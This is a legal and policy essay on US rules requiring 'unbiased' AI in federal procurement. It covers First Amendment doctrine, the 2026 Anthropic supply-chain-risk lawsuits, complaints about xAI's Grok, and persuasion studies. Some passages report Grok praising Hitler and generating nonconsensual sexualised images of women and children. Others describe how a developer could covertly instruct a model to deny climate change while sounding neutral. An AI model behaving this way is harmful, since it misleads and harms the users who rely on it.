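In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld rules that stopped clinics in a federal family-planning programme from advising patients on abortion. The Court reasoned that the government had chosen to fund one activity and not another, and that the clinics could still discuss abortion outside the funded project. It later explained *Rust* as a case about government speech, in which the government may choose the message it pays people to deliver. A chatbot that explains benefits on an agency's website fits this description well. But in *Legal Services Corporation v. Velazquez* (2001), the Court held that Congress could not stop federally funded lawyers for the poor from challenging welfare laws, because those lawyers speak for their clients.

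In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down Congress's requirement that groups taking federal money to fight HIV abroad adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court held that the government can set conditions that define the programme it is paying for, but cannot use the money to control what recipients say elsewhere. The requirement affected speech outside the programme because an organisation cannot profess a belief on federal projects and disown it the rest of the time.

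In two 1996 cases, the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects government contractors from retaliation for their speech or political allegiance. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr*, a rubbish collector said that a Kansas county had ended his contract because he criticised its commissioners. In *O'Hare Truck Service v. City of Northlake*, a towing company said that an Illinois city had dropped it because its owner backed the mayor's opponent. When a contractor claims retaliation for speech, as in *Umbehr*, judges weigh that speech against the government's interests as a buyer, and the government wins if it would have ended the contract anyway. The Court left open whether a company bidding for its first contract has the same protection.

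In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the NRA, a gun-rights group, alleged that New York's financial regulator had threatened insurers to make them drop it as a customer. The Supreme Court unanimously let the lawsuit proceed, because officials may criticise a group but may not coerce others into punishing it for its views.

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media platforms could remove or demote posts. It sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But the majority wrote that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges posts in its main feed, and that a state cannot require a different mix merely because it thinks that mix would be more balanced.

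| Doctrine | Agency-only rule | Company-wide rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Funded programmes and government speech** (*Rust*) | Strong support, because an agency can decide what its own tools write | Little support, because a public chatbot does not speak for the government |
| **Unconstitutional conditions** (*Alliance for Open Society*) | Probably lawful if the vendor can sell a different version to everyone else | Probably unlawful, because the condition controls speech outside the contract |
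| **Retaliation** (*Umbehr*, *O'Hare*) | An agency may reject a slanted model, but may not use slant as a pretext for punishing the developer's opinions | Ending a contract over the public chatbot's answers could be retaliation, if those answers are the developer's speech |
| **Indirect coercion** (*Vullo*) | No problem unless officials press integrators to drop a developer because of its views | The same, with a greater risk if officials also threaten the developer's private customers |
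| **Editorial choice** (*Moody*) | Little effect, because the developer keeps control of its other products | A strong objection, because the government would be imposing its own idea of balance |

The two kinds of rule can overlap in practice, because a developer may sell everyone the same model to save money. The cost of a separate model alone probably does not make an agency-only rule unconstitutional, since the clinics in *Rust* had to pay to keep their abortion work separate. A developer would have a better argument if a contract made separation impossible, for example by dictating the training data for the one model from which it builds all its products. GSA's June 2026 draft, which covered the selection of training data, came closer to doing this than the final clause does.

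### Whether a model's answers are speech

Some of these arguments work only if the First Amendment protects a model's answers, and courts have not settled that. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, to treat the output of Character.AI's chatbot as speech. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company makes an expressive choice when it lets an AI tool decide which posts to remove.

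The opposing view is that developers express themselves through the rules they train a model to follow. xAI made a similar argument when it called Colorado's law compelled speech, and EFF argues that the First Amendment does not let the government coerce a company into rewriting its code.

Legal protection for a model's slant may depend on whether the developer chose the slant or the model absorbed it from its training text. A developer that trains a model to follow written principles has chosen what the model should convey. The order's ban on "intentionally" encoding partisan judgements therefore covers the conduct with the strongest claim to protection. This matters little when an agency is buying tools for its own use, but it would be a serious problem for a rule about public chatbots.

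### Vague terms and who could sue

A vendor could also object that "ideological dogmas" is too vague to obey. Courts can strike down vague laws because people cannot tell what is forbidden and officials can enforce the law as they please. Courts tolerate more vagueness when the government is spending money. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), the Supreme Court upheld a law that required a federal arts agency to consider "general standards of decency" when awarding grants, although it accepted that similar wording could be unconstitutional in a criminal law.

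An agency can therefore probably rely on a loose idea of neutrality when it compares bids. A vendor would have a stronger case if an agency used the same loose idea to charge it decommissioning costs, or if the government sued it under the False Claims Act. Vagueness would do the most harm in a company-wide rule, because a cautious developer would keep its public chatbot from saying anything an official might call ideological.

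To sue in federal court, a person needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. A vendor that lost a contract would have standing, and a trade association could sue on behalf of its members. A company that lost a competition could also file a bid protest, a procedure for challenging contract awards. But these companies want to keep selling to the government, so they may prefer to comply.

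Ordinary users have less to lose by suing but would struggle to show standing. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users complained that the Biden administration had pressed platforms to remove their posts. The Supreme Court ruled against them, largely because they could not show that this pressure, rather than the platforms' own policies, had led to the removals. A ChatGPT user who blamed a federal contract for a change in the chatbot's answers would face the same difficulty.

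### Whether GSA can write a government-wide rule

Palantir's objection to GSA's authority is about how power is divided within the government. Congress made GSA, the Pentagon and NASA jointly responsible for a single Federal Acquisition Regulation, which covers most of the executive branch. An agency acting alone may adopt only purchasing rules that carry out government-wide policy within that agency or meet its own particular needs. Many other agencies buy AI through GSA's contracts, so critics can argue that its AI clause is a government-wide rule that lacks the Pentagon's and NASA's approval.

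GSA can reply that it is setting terms for its own contracts, that Congress authorised it to buy on other agencies' behalf, and that those agencies can buy elsewhere. The last point has been weaker since March 2025, when Trump told agencies to plan for GSA to buy common goods and services for them. Even so, a court might accept the clause as GSA's way of carrying out OMB's memo. If GSA lost, the three agencies could put the same wording into the joint regulation, so the objection might only delay the clause.

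A vendor could also challenge the president's authority. A statute lets him set purchasing policies that make government buying more economical and efficient. Several appeals courts refused to let President Biden use this power to make contractors' employees get COVID-19 vaccinations, partly because the rule concerned public health rather than what the government was buying. Requiring accurate answers from a chatbot that an agency buys is much easier to justify, but a rule about the chatbot a vendor offers the public would have a weakness similar to the vaccine rule's.

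### How the Anthropic dispute began

In 2026 two federal courts ruled on what the government may do to an AI company that rejects its terms. The dispute was about how the military could use Anthropic's Claude. No agency had found that Claude violated the Unbiased AI Principles.

Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that Anthropic's terms for military users came to allow foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but never mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, accepted those two limits. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

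That autumn the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two limits. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo ordering officials to put "any lawful use" terms in every AI contract. The same passage rejected models with ideological "tuning", but the negotiations with Anthropic were about how the Pentagon could use Claude.

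On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but gave the company three days to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might compromise government systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. He was thus threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

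### The ban and the designation

The next afternoon Trump called Anthropic "woke" and its staff "Leftwing nut jobs", and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Agencies that relied on it, such as the Pentagon, had six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth accused the company of putting "Silicon Valley ideology" above American lives. Neither man cited a biased answer from Claude. Hegseth also announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence.

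Within days, the Treasury, the State Department, the General Services Administration and other agencies were cutting off access. On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memo justifying the decision, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

Anthropic sued on 9 March. It had to bring two cases because only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under one of the statutes. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked Trump's ban, Hegseth's boycott and the designation under the other statute.

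On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing. MeriTalk reported that the judges saw only a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". They considered this less serious than the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a conflict.

### Why Anthropic won in California

In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin held that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company's rhetoric and ideology, and Michael's memo said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

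The government then had to prove that it would have taken the same steps if Anthropic had said nothing in public, and Lin found that it had not done so. The limits had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk. The government had also stopped defending its main claim, that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, because Anthropic cannot access a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems.

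Government lawyers wanted Lin to apply the more lenient test from *Umbehr*. She refused because that test applies when the government is managing its contracts. She viewed a ban across all agencies and a boycott of Anthropic by military contractors as uses of sovereign power, meant partly to deter other companies. She added that Anthropic would have won under the lenient test too, since the measures went far beyond any security concern.

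Lin also ruled that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond. The statute in her case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she held that it did not apply to a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. She rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his presidential powers, and she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. She did not decide whether the government had discriminated against Anthropic's viewpoint, which was the question most directly relevant to neutrality rules.

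*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a vendor keeps control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from another vendor, but it does not explain why agencies with no military role had to stop using Claude.

### Why Anthropic lost in Washington

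On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The statute in that case defines a supply chain risk more broadly, as the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive. Training Claude not to perform certain tasks was enough to count as manipulation, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

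Anthropic replied that it could not switch off a model the Pentagon was already using. The majority answered that the military would need new versions, and that Anthropic could train restrictions into each one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the judges also considered any lack of advance notice harmless, because Hegseth had since heard the company's objections and rejected them.

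The majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy but found that the advocacy had not caused the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints the passage. Katsas pointed out that the Pentagon had worked with Anthropic for years while the company campaigned publicly on AI safety, and acted only when the company refused a term the Pentagon considered essential. He thought that rhetoric like Hegseth's was seldom a sound basis for judging whether a government action is lawful.

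Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage", and so requires deception. She warned that without this requirement, Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. She would have decided the case on the statute, so she did not reach the free speech question.

The two courts drew opposite conclusions from the same few days, partly because Anthropic refused the contract term and criticised the government in a single public statement. Katsas had good reason to think that Anthropic would have lost its military work for the refusal alone. Lin better explains why the punishment went so much further. They also differed partly because Lin was also reviewing Trump's ban and Hegseth's boycott, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only Claude's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply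 chain. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) supports part of each view. It argues that punishing a company for refusing to take part in something is not automatically punishing speech, but treats the "woke" remarks as near-admissions that officials also disliked Anthropic's opinions.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit panel or the full court to rehear the case. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. It also challenged the rulings on notice, due process and retaliation. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing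 Bid*).

The request was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. It has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until it acts, contractors cannot use Claude in their Pentagon work, despite Anthropic's victory in California. Congress could also intervene. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reported in July that a defence spending bill would forbid the government from designating a domestic company for declining contract terms.

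### What the rulings mean for neutrality rules

Neither court ruled on the Unbiased AI Principles, but Katsas's reasoning would help an agency enforce them. A vendor that rejected a neutrality clause and lost the contract would find it hard to prove retaliation, because the agency could cite the refusal as its reason. The vendor could still argue that the clause was an unconstitutional condition, especially if it covered the vendor's public chatbot.

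The D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate" could matter more. Every developer shapes its model's answers through training, so the Pentagon could in principle treat political tuning as a supply chain risk and skip the notices and correction periods in its contract templates. It would still have to show a danger to national security, which is much harder for a one-sided essay on taxes than for a defence system that might refuse to fire. National Law Review warns that the ruling might even cover a software company that can cut off customers who do not pay. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by CCIA, an industry group that supported Anthropic in court, calls the precedent "troubling" for similar reasons.

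Lin's ruling gives vendors some protection against a neutrality finding that is only a pretext. She treated officials' public insults and hasty paperwork as evidence of their real motive. Michael wrote his memo one business day after Hegseth announced the result. An agency that ended a contract over political bias would be safer in either court if its records showed that the model had failed a known test before any official criticized its developer as "woke".

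## When a neutrality rule becomes political control

Courts can help a vendor only after an official has acted and the vendor has sued. But a neutrality rule can change what a chatbot writes without any official action or lawsuit, because a company that fears losing government business may adjust its model.

### Where the leverage comes from

The vaguer the standard, the more a vendor depends on the goodwill of whoever applies it. Under the Unbiased AI Principles, that person is usually a contracting officer, who may have political superiors with strong opinions. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* (2025) compares the order's undefined terms with the "public interest" standard of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting. The commission's chairman invoked that standard without defining it when reviewing a merger involving CBS, which Trump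 was suing for $20 billion. The law firm Baker Botts warned that under GSA's March draft, an official could treat a company's routine checks for demographic bias as forbidden ideology.

Officials also can't control a vendor this way unless it needs government contracts. Many AI companies seem to need future contracts more than their current ones, which bring in little money. GSA sells agencies access to Grok for 42 cents and has sold rival chatbots for a dollar. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings researcher, says in Reuters' *Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* (2026) that the companies want federal employees to become unable to imagine working without AI. A vendor could lose the more lucrative contracts that follow by annoying the wrong official. But that dependence would also protect the vendor, because an agency whose staff rely on one chatbot can't easily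 suspend it. A small integrator with only federal customers doesn't have this protection.

The public is affected only if the developer sells everyone the same model. Then one official's objection to an answer about immigration could change what millions of people with no dealings with the agency read. A separate government version would limit the damage to the agency, and a precise standard would give the official much less to threaten the developer with. Officials have the most leverage when the rule is vague, they alone decide what breaches it, the developer needs the government's business, and the public uses the same model.

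Officials can also use a neutral model for partisan purposes. In 2025, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting team, were looking for humanities grants to cancel. They asked ChatGPT to decide in under 120 characters whether grants counted as DEI, according to GovExec's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026). The staff made the political judgement when they wrote the question. Trump's order doesn't prevent this, because it restrains the company that supplies the model, not the official who uses it, and it exempts judgements that the user prompts.

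### Changing a product before anyone asks

In anticipatory compliance, a company changes its product to suit officials before anyone orders it to. No document records a demand, so nobody has anything to challenge in court. Days after Trump signed the order, GovExec's *Trump's order to remove 'woke' AI from government may have 'downstream impacts'* (2025) reported warnings from experts and advocates that the order would chill free speech.

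The Brennan Center, a liberal law institute, described how a company might do this quietly, by telling a model to deny the effects of climate change or to treat Trump's executive orders as authoritative on disputed subjects. The answers would still sound neutral, so users would be less likely to notice than if a filter blocked the word "climate". A company might also weaken its rules on abuse. WBHM's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* quoted a critic who said that most of the "woke" answers conservatives complain about are refusals to confirm conspiracy theories or racist claims.

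Showing that a company has done any of this is much harder than describing how it could. A model's answers may move to the right because the developer wanted to keep conservative customers, because its researchers fixed a real slant, or because the new model had different training text. A fair test would compare companies that sell to the government with companies that don't. Suppose, with invented figures, that researchers ask ten models, five of them from federal vendors, the same 200 questions before and after a new rule. The vendors' models move 6 points to the right on a 100-point scale, and the other five move 4 points. Only the 2-point difference could be a response to the rule, and with so few companies, even that might be due to chance.

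The subjects on which a model changed would also help explain why it changed. If it became more even-handed on all subjects, the rule may simply have worked. If it changed mainly on the subjects officials had complained about, and adopted their version of disputed facts, fear is a better explanation. Internal messages would be the best evidence, and a congressional committee could subpoena them. So far the public evidence consists mostly of policy changes, such as Meta's and Anthropic's, that fit several explanations, so anticipatory compliance is plausible but nobody has demonstrated it.

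### The enforcement record

No agency appears to have refused, suspended or ended a contract under the Unbiased AI Principles by early December 2026. The closest case is a bid that xAI lost in April to build a Grok-based product for the Department of Veterans Affairs. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the chatbot had not met the department's requirements, but did not say that neutrality was one of them. Federal agencies dropped Anthropic over a dispute about military uses of Claude, as MeriTalk's *Trump Bans Federal Agencies From Using Anthropic’s AI* reported, not for breaching the principles.

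The record is empty partly because GSA's clause and the Pentagon's templates date from October. MeriTalk noted that the Pentagon also set no department-wide deadline for using its templates. Early in a dispute, an agency can send a notice, and a vendor can rewrite a system prompt in response, without either telling the public. Vendors may therefore have come under pressure even though none has publicly lost a contract.

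### The complaint about Grok

On 28 August 2025, more than 30 advocacy groups asked OMB to apply the government's order to Grok and bar it from federal work. In Public Citizen's *Coalition Urges OMB to Block Federal Adoption of xAI’s Grok*, they cited the model's "ideological bias, erratic behavior, and tolerance for hate speech". Grok had praised Hitler the month before. Axios (2025) pointed out that most of the groups oppose many of Trump's policies and were using one of his rules to make their case.

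Four weeks later, GSA made Grok available to every agency until March 2027, in what GSA (2025) advertised as its cheapest and longest AI deal so far. The groups wrote again in October in Public Citizen's *Urgent Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2025), asking OMB to suspend Grok until someone had checked it against the order, and to publish any safety tests.

The October letter relied heavily on Senate testimony by Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser. When Senator Jacky Rosen read him examples of Grok's antisemitic posts, he replied that they "obviously aren't truth seeking and accurate". Senator Ed Markey then asked about a model that described itself as trained on conservative ideology. Kratsios said it would violate the order "if the model wasn't truth seeking or accurate". The groups overstated this testimony when they called it an official acknowledgement that Grok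 breaches the order, because Kratsios conceded only that particular answers were bad and made no finding about the model. Although Markey had asked about ideology, Kratsios answered with the truth-seeking principle and did not mention neutrality.

In February 2026, after Grok had produced sexualised images of women and children without consent, Public Citizen's letter *Third Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2026) repeated the earlier demands and called for an investigation. The images are a strong reason to stop using a product, but they have little to do with truth-seeking or neutrality. The groups had a better basis in OMB's separate memo on AI use, which tells agencies to stop using systems whose serious risks they cannot reduce. An essay in the Yale Journal on Regulation likewise relies on the government's safety and risk-management standards to argue that it must suspend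 Grok.

### The government's response

The groups said OMB had not replied to their first two letters, according to Decrypt. The government's main defence came from an unnamed official, who told FedScoop that GSA's AI safety team had tested Grok 4 and found it met the agency's guidelines. GSA and OMB gave no comment for FedScoop's *Advocacy groups escalate fight over Grok in government after OneGov deal*, and xAI sent an automatic reply reading "Legacy Media Lies". The October letter had asked GSA to publish its assessment. Without the published assessment, outsiders can't tell whether the team tested for political slant.

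Some officials also had doubts about Grok. The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026) reported that a GSA team had sent the agency's leaders a report describing Grok's "broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". The Pentagon team responsible for ethical AI had questioned whether Grok met government standards. GSA's Josh Gruenbaum replied that the agency had reviewed xAI's models rigorously and followed its usual procedures. He also assured the White House chief of staff that the government's Grok is separate from the public one, according to a summary of the Journal's report on the left-wing blog Daily Kos, *Elon Musk's awful AI scores another win, courtesy of Donald Trump*. That separation could be a good answer to complaints about posts on X, but it would also mean that test results for the public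 Grok, good or bad, are weak evidence about the version agencies use.

Federal employees have hardly used Grok. In the government's 2025 inventory, Reuters found more than 400 uses of AI that named a vendor. Of these, 234 involved OpenAI's models, 33 Google's, 26 Anthropic's and three Grok. The inventory leaves out the Pentagon, which has an agreement with xAI worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon announced in early 2026 that it was adding Grok to its unclassified AI service, and in May it cleared xAI and six other companies for its classified networks.

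### Selective enforcement or none

An article in Lawfare, whose author belongs to one of the groups behind the complaint, argues that the White House cares about ideological bias only "on paper" and accepts certain biases. Selective enforcement would mean punishing one vendor for a fault that officials overlooked in another. Officials have not punished anyone under the principles, so the record so far is consistent with a rule that nobody enforces. If they were using the order to favour conservative models, the obvious first target would be OpenAI's GPT models, which agencies use most and which people of both parties rated the most left-leaning in the large American survey.

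Two reasons for suspicion remain. GSA signed the Grok deal during a public controversy over the behaviour the order describes, and xAI's founder had until recently been a senior figure in the administration. Officials also called Anthropic "woke" while excluding it on other grounds, so political labels do influence decisions about vendors. A clearer test will come when an agency sends its first notice of non-compliance. If the notice went to OpenAI for a one-sided answer about taxes, and xAI had faced no consequences after Grok gave the same agency an equally one-sided answer, the charge of selective enforcement would have real support.

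GSA's deal with xAI for Grok predates OMB's memo, but any agreement that replaces it in March 2027 will have to address the principles.

### How far a slanted chatbot moves its users

This matters mainly because, as several experiments suggest, a chatbot's politics can influence people. In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), Potter, Lai and colleagues had 935 registered American voters exchange five messages with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4 about the presidential candidates. Although nobody had told the models to persuade anyone, the Democratic nominee's lead among the participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. This is the most relevant result for ordinary chatbots, though it compares voters' answers just before and just after a single conversation.

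*Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025) tested how deliberately slanted chatbots affect people's political views and choices. Jillian Fisher and her colleagues recruited 299 Democrats and Republicans and gave some a chatbot with hidden instructions to be liberal or conservative, and others a neutral one. Those with a slanted chatbot moved towards its side when forming opinions on unfamiliar topics and when dividing a city's budget, even if its politics were the opposite of their own. Participants who knew more about AI moved slightly less.

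Chatbots that openly argue for a candidate also persuade people. *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to chatbots arguing for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the effect was about 10 points. The experiments measured how warmly people felt about a candidate or how they meant to vote, and most of these shifts would not have changed an actual vote.

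The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025) by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, involved 76,977 people in Britain, 19 models and 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, so a government that enforced truthfulness well might also limit manipulation.

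A shift of a few points is small for one person but could decide a close election if a popular chatbot moved millions of people the same way. The effect would come from public chatbots, not from a tool that summarises cybersecurity reports for the Energy Department. The experiments support both sides of the argument about neutrality rules, because the more chatbots can sway people, the more serious a developer's slant is and the more dangerous a government's power to alter it.

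### The supporters' case

Supporters argue that the government, like any customer, has a right to specify what it buys. Taxpayers of every party pay for an agency's chatbot, and no agency would accept a printed benefits guide that made jokes about Republicans. This argument is convincing for the product the agency receives. But customers normally specify what they want in terms the supplier can check, such as a decibel limit for quiet printers. A demand for a "neutral" chatbot leaves the supplier to guess, so the right to specify a product is an argument for a precise clause.

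The second argument is that developers already impose values on everyone and answer to nobody. The order's preamble, in the Federal Register, predicts that Americans of all ages will rely on AI to learn and get information. A few companies decide how their models treat abortion or immigration, and some of their choices are hard to defend. In research described in a Brookings commentary, OpenAI's moderation system was likely to reject television violence, including animated superhero fights suitable for children. The commentary concludes that such decisions "are not for the government to make", whether by banning content or requiring it. Supporters can fairly answer that this leaves the public with no say. Users can switch to another chatbot, but that helps little if most chatbots lean the same way. Still, the usual remedy for unaccountable power is to expose it, and officials who can suspend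 a model over an undefined fault are not very accountable either.

Supporters also say the remedy is mild. OMB's memo bans no model and mainly calls for documents that large developers already publish. Axios thought it read like the government's usual approach to high-risk contracts. Supporters are right about the memo, and its mildness may explain why no vendor has publicly refused to comply. But the Energy Department's clause, which regulates the answers themselves, and GSA's power to suspend a model at any time are less mild.

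The best evidence for the order's supporters is that most tests find leading models lean left, so the order addresses a real fault. But a government could ask vendors to add a simple instruction to be neutral, and to prove that it works, without using the order's language about dogma.

### The critics' case

Critics of the order should meet the same standard of evidence. The Brookings article that made the comparison with broadcasting also calls the order "top-down censorship" and likens it to China's controls. This is exaggerated, because the order does not decide which chatbots the public may use. The article also asks whether developers who work to reduce discrimination would lose federal contracts. Sixteen months after the order, no developer appears to have lost one for that reason.

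Critics have a stronger case when they call the principles too vague to apply, since GSA dropped most of the language from its clause. Their warning about smaller companies is plausible but untested. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology industry group, told Will that parts of GSA's final clause could still discourage companies from selling to the government, but it gave no count of companies that had left.

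The complaint about Grok is also in tension with the critics' other arguments. EPIC signed the October letter asking OMB to suspend Grok under the order, then later joined the EFF and others in telling GSA that the same principles gave officials too much discretion. The two positions are compatible if the groups only want the administration to follow its own rule while it exists, and praise for Hitler is an easy case under almost any definition of truth. But the groups fear that officials will use the same power, to suspend a model for "ideological bias" pending a review, against other companies. Any objection that the standard is too vague to enforce against ChatGPT also applies to Grok's milder political answers.

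### Safeguards

A government that wants neutral chatbots can reduce the risk of political control in several ways.

| Safeguard | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **Published topics, scoring and pass mark** | An official's freedom to invent a breach | Developers may train for the test |
| **Independent evaluators** | Officials' control over the result | Someone has to choose and pay the evaluators |
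| **Disclosure instead of rules on answers** | Officials' influence over wording | A slant can continue once the vendor has disclosed it |
| **Several vendors** | The effect of one slanted model | All the models may lean the same way |
| **Imagining one's opponents in charge** | One-sided or vague wording | It depends on the honesty of whoever does it |

Publishing the test would reduce officials' leverage the most, because a vendor could check its own model and dispute a bad result. Corynne McSherry of the EFF told Will that requirements should make sense to contractors and to "the relatively educated public". For example, an agency could promise to pass any model that is equally willing to write for either party in at least 95% of paired requests, without revealing the requests in advance.

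Independent evaluators would help most where the government has an interest in the answer, as it does with questions about the president. A panel with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats could rate a sample of answers, and the agency could act only when a majority of each group saw the same slant. That would protect vendors from a purely partisan finding. However, the panel would miss any falsehood that both parties believe, so the agency would need subject experts to check the facts.

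The order comes closer to providing disclosure than any other safeguard, but the required disclosures have a gap. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reported that GSA's clause requires vendors to reveal whether anyone modified the model to suit a foreign government. OMB's memo has a similar provision. Neither covers a change that a federal official requested in a phone call. Requiring vendors to disclose those changes too would add almost no burden and would expose informal pressure. It would not expose changes that vendors made because they guessed what officials wanted, since there would be no request to report. Disclosure also works less well when the vendor did not develop the model. The Pentagon's guidance accepts that an integrator will usually know less about a model than the company that built it, according to Harper.

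Buying from several vendors lets staff compare answers and makes any single model less important. GSA has agreements with most leading American developers, but agencies' use is much more concentrated. OpenAI's models account for most of the named uses Reuters counted. Having several vendors also offers little protection if the same vague clause applies to all of them.

The last check, which is easy to do before a rule takes effect, is for its drafters to imagine the other party enforcing it. GSA's reference to "unsolicited ideological content" fails this check because a Democratic official could apply it to a chatbot that describes sex as binary, and a Republican official could apply it to one that mentions systemic racism. The Biden administration's demand that vendors prevent "toxic" content also fails, since Trump's appointees would have decided what was toxic. A duty to publish system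 prompts, or to write speeches for both parties equally well, would mean much the same whichever party was in office.
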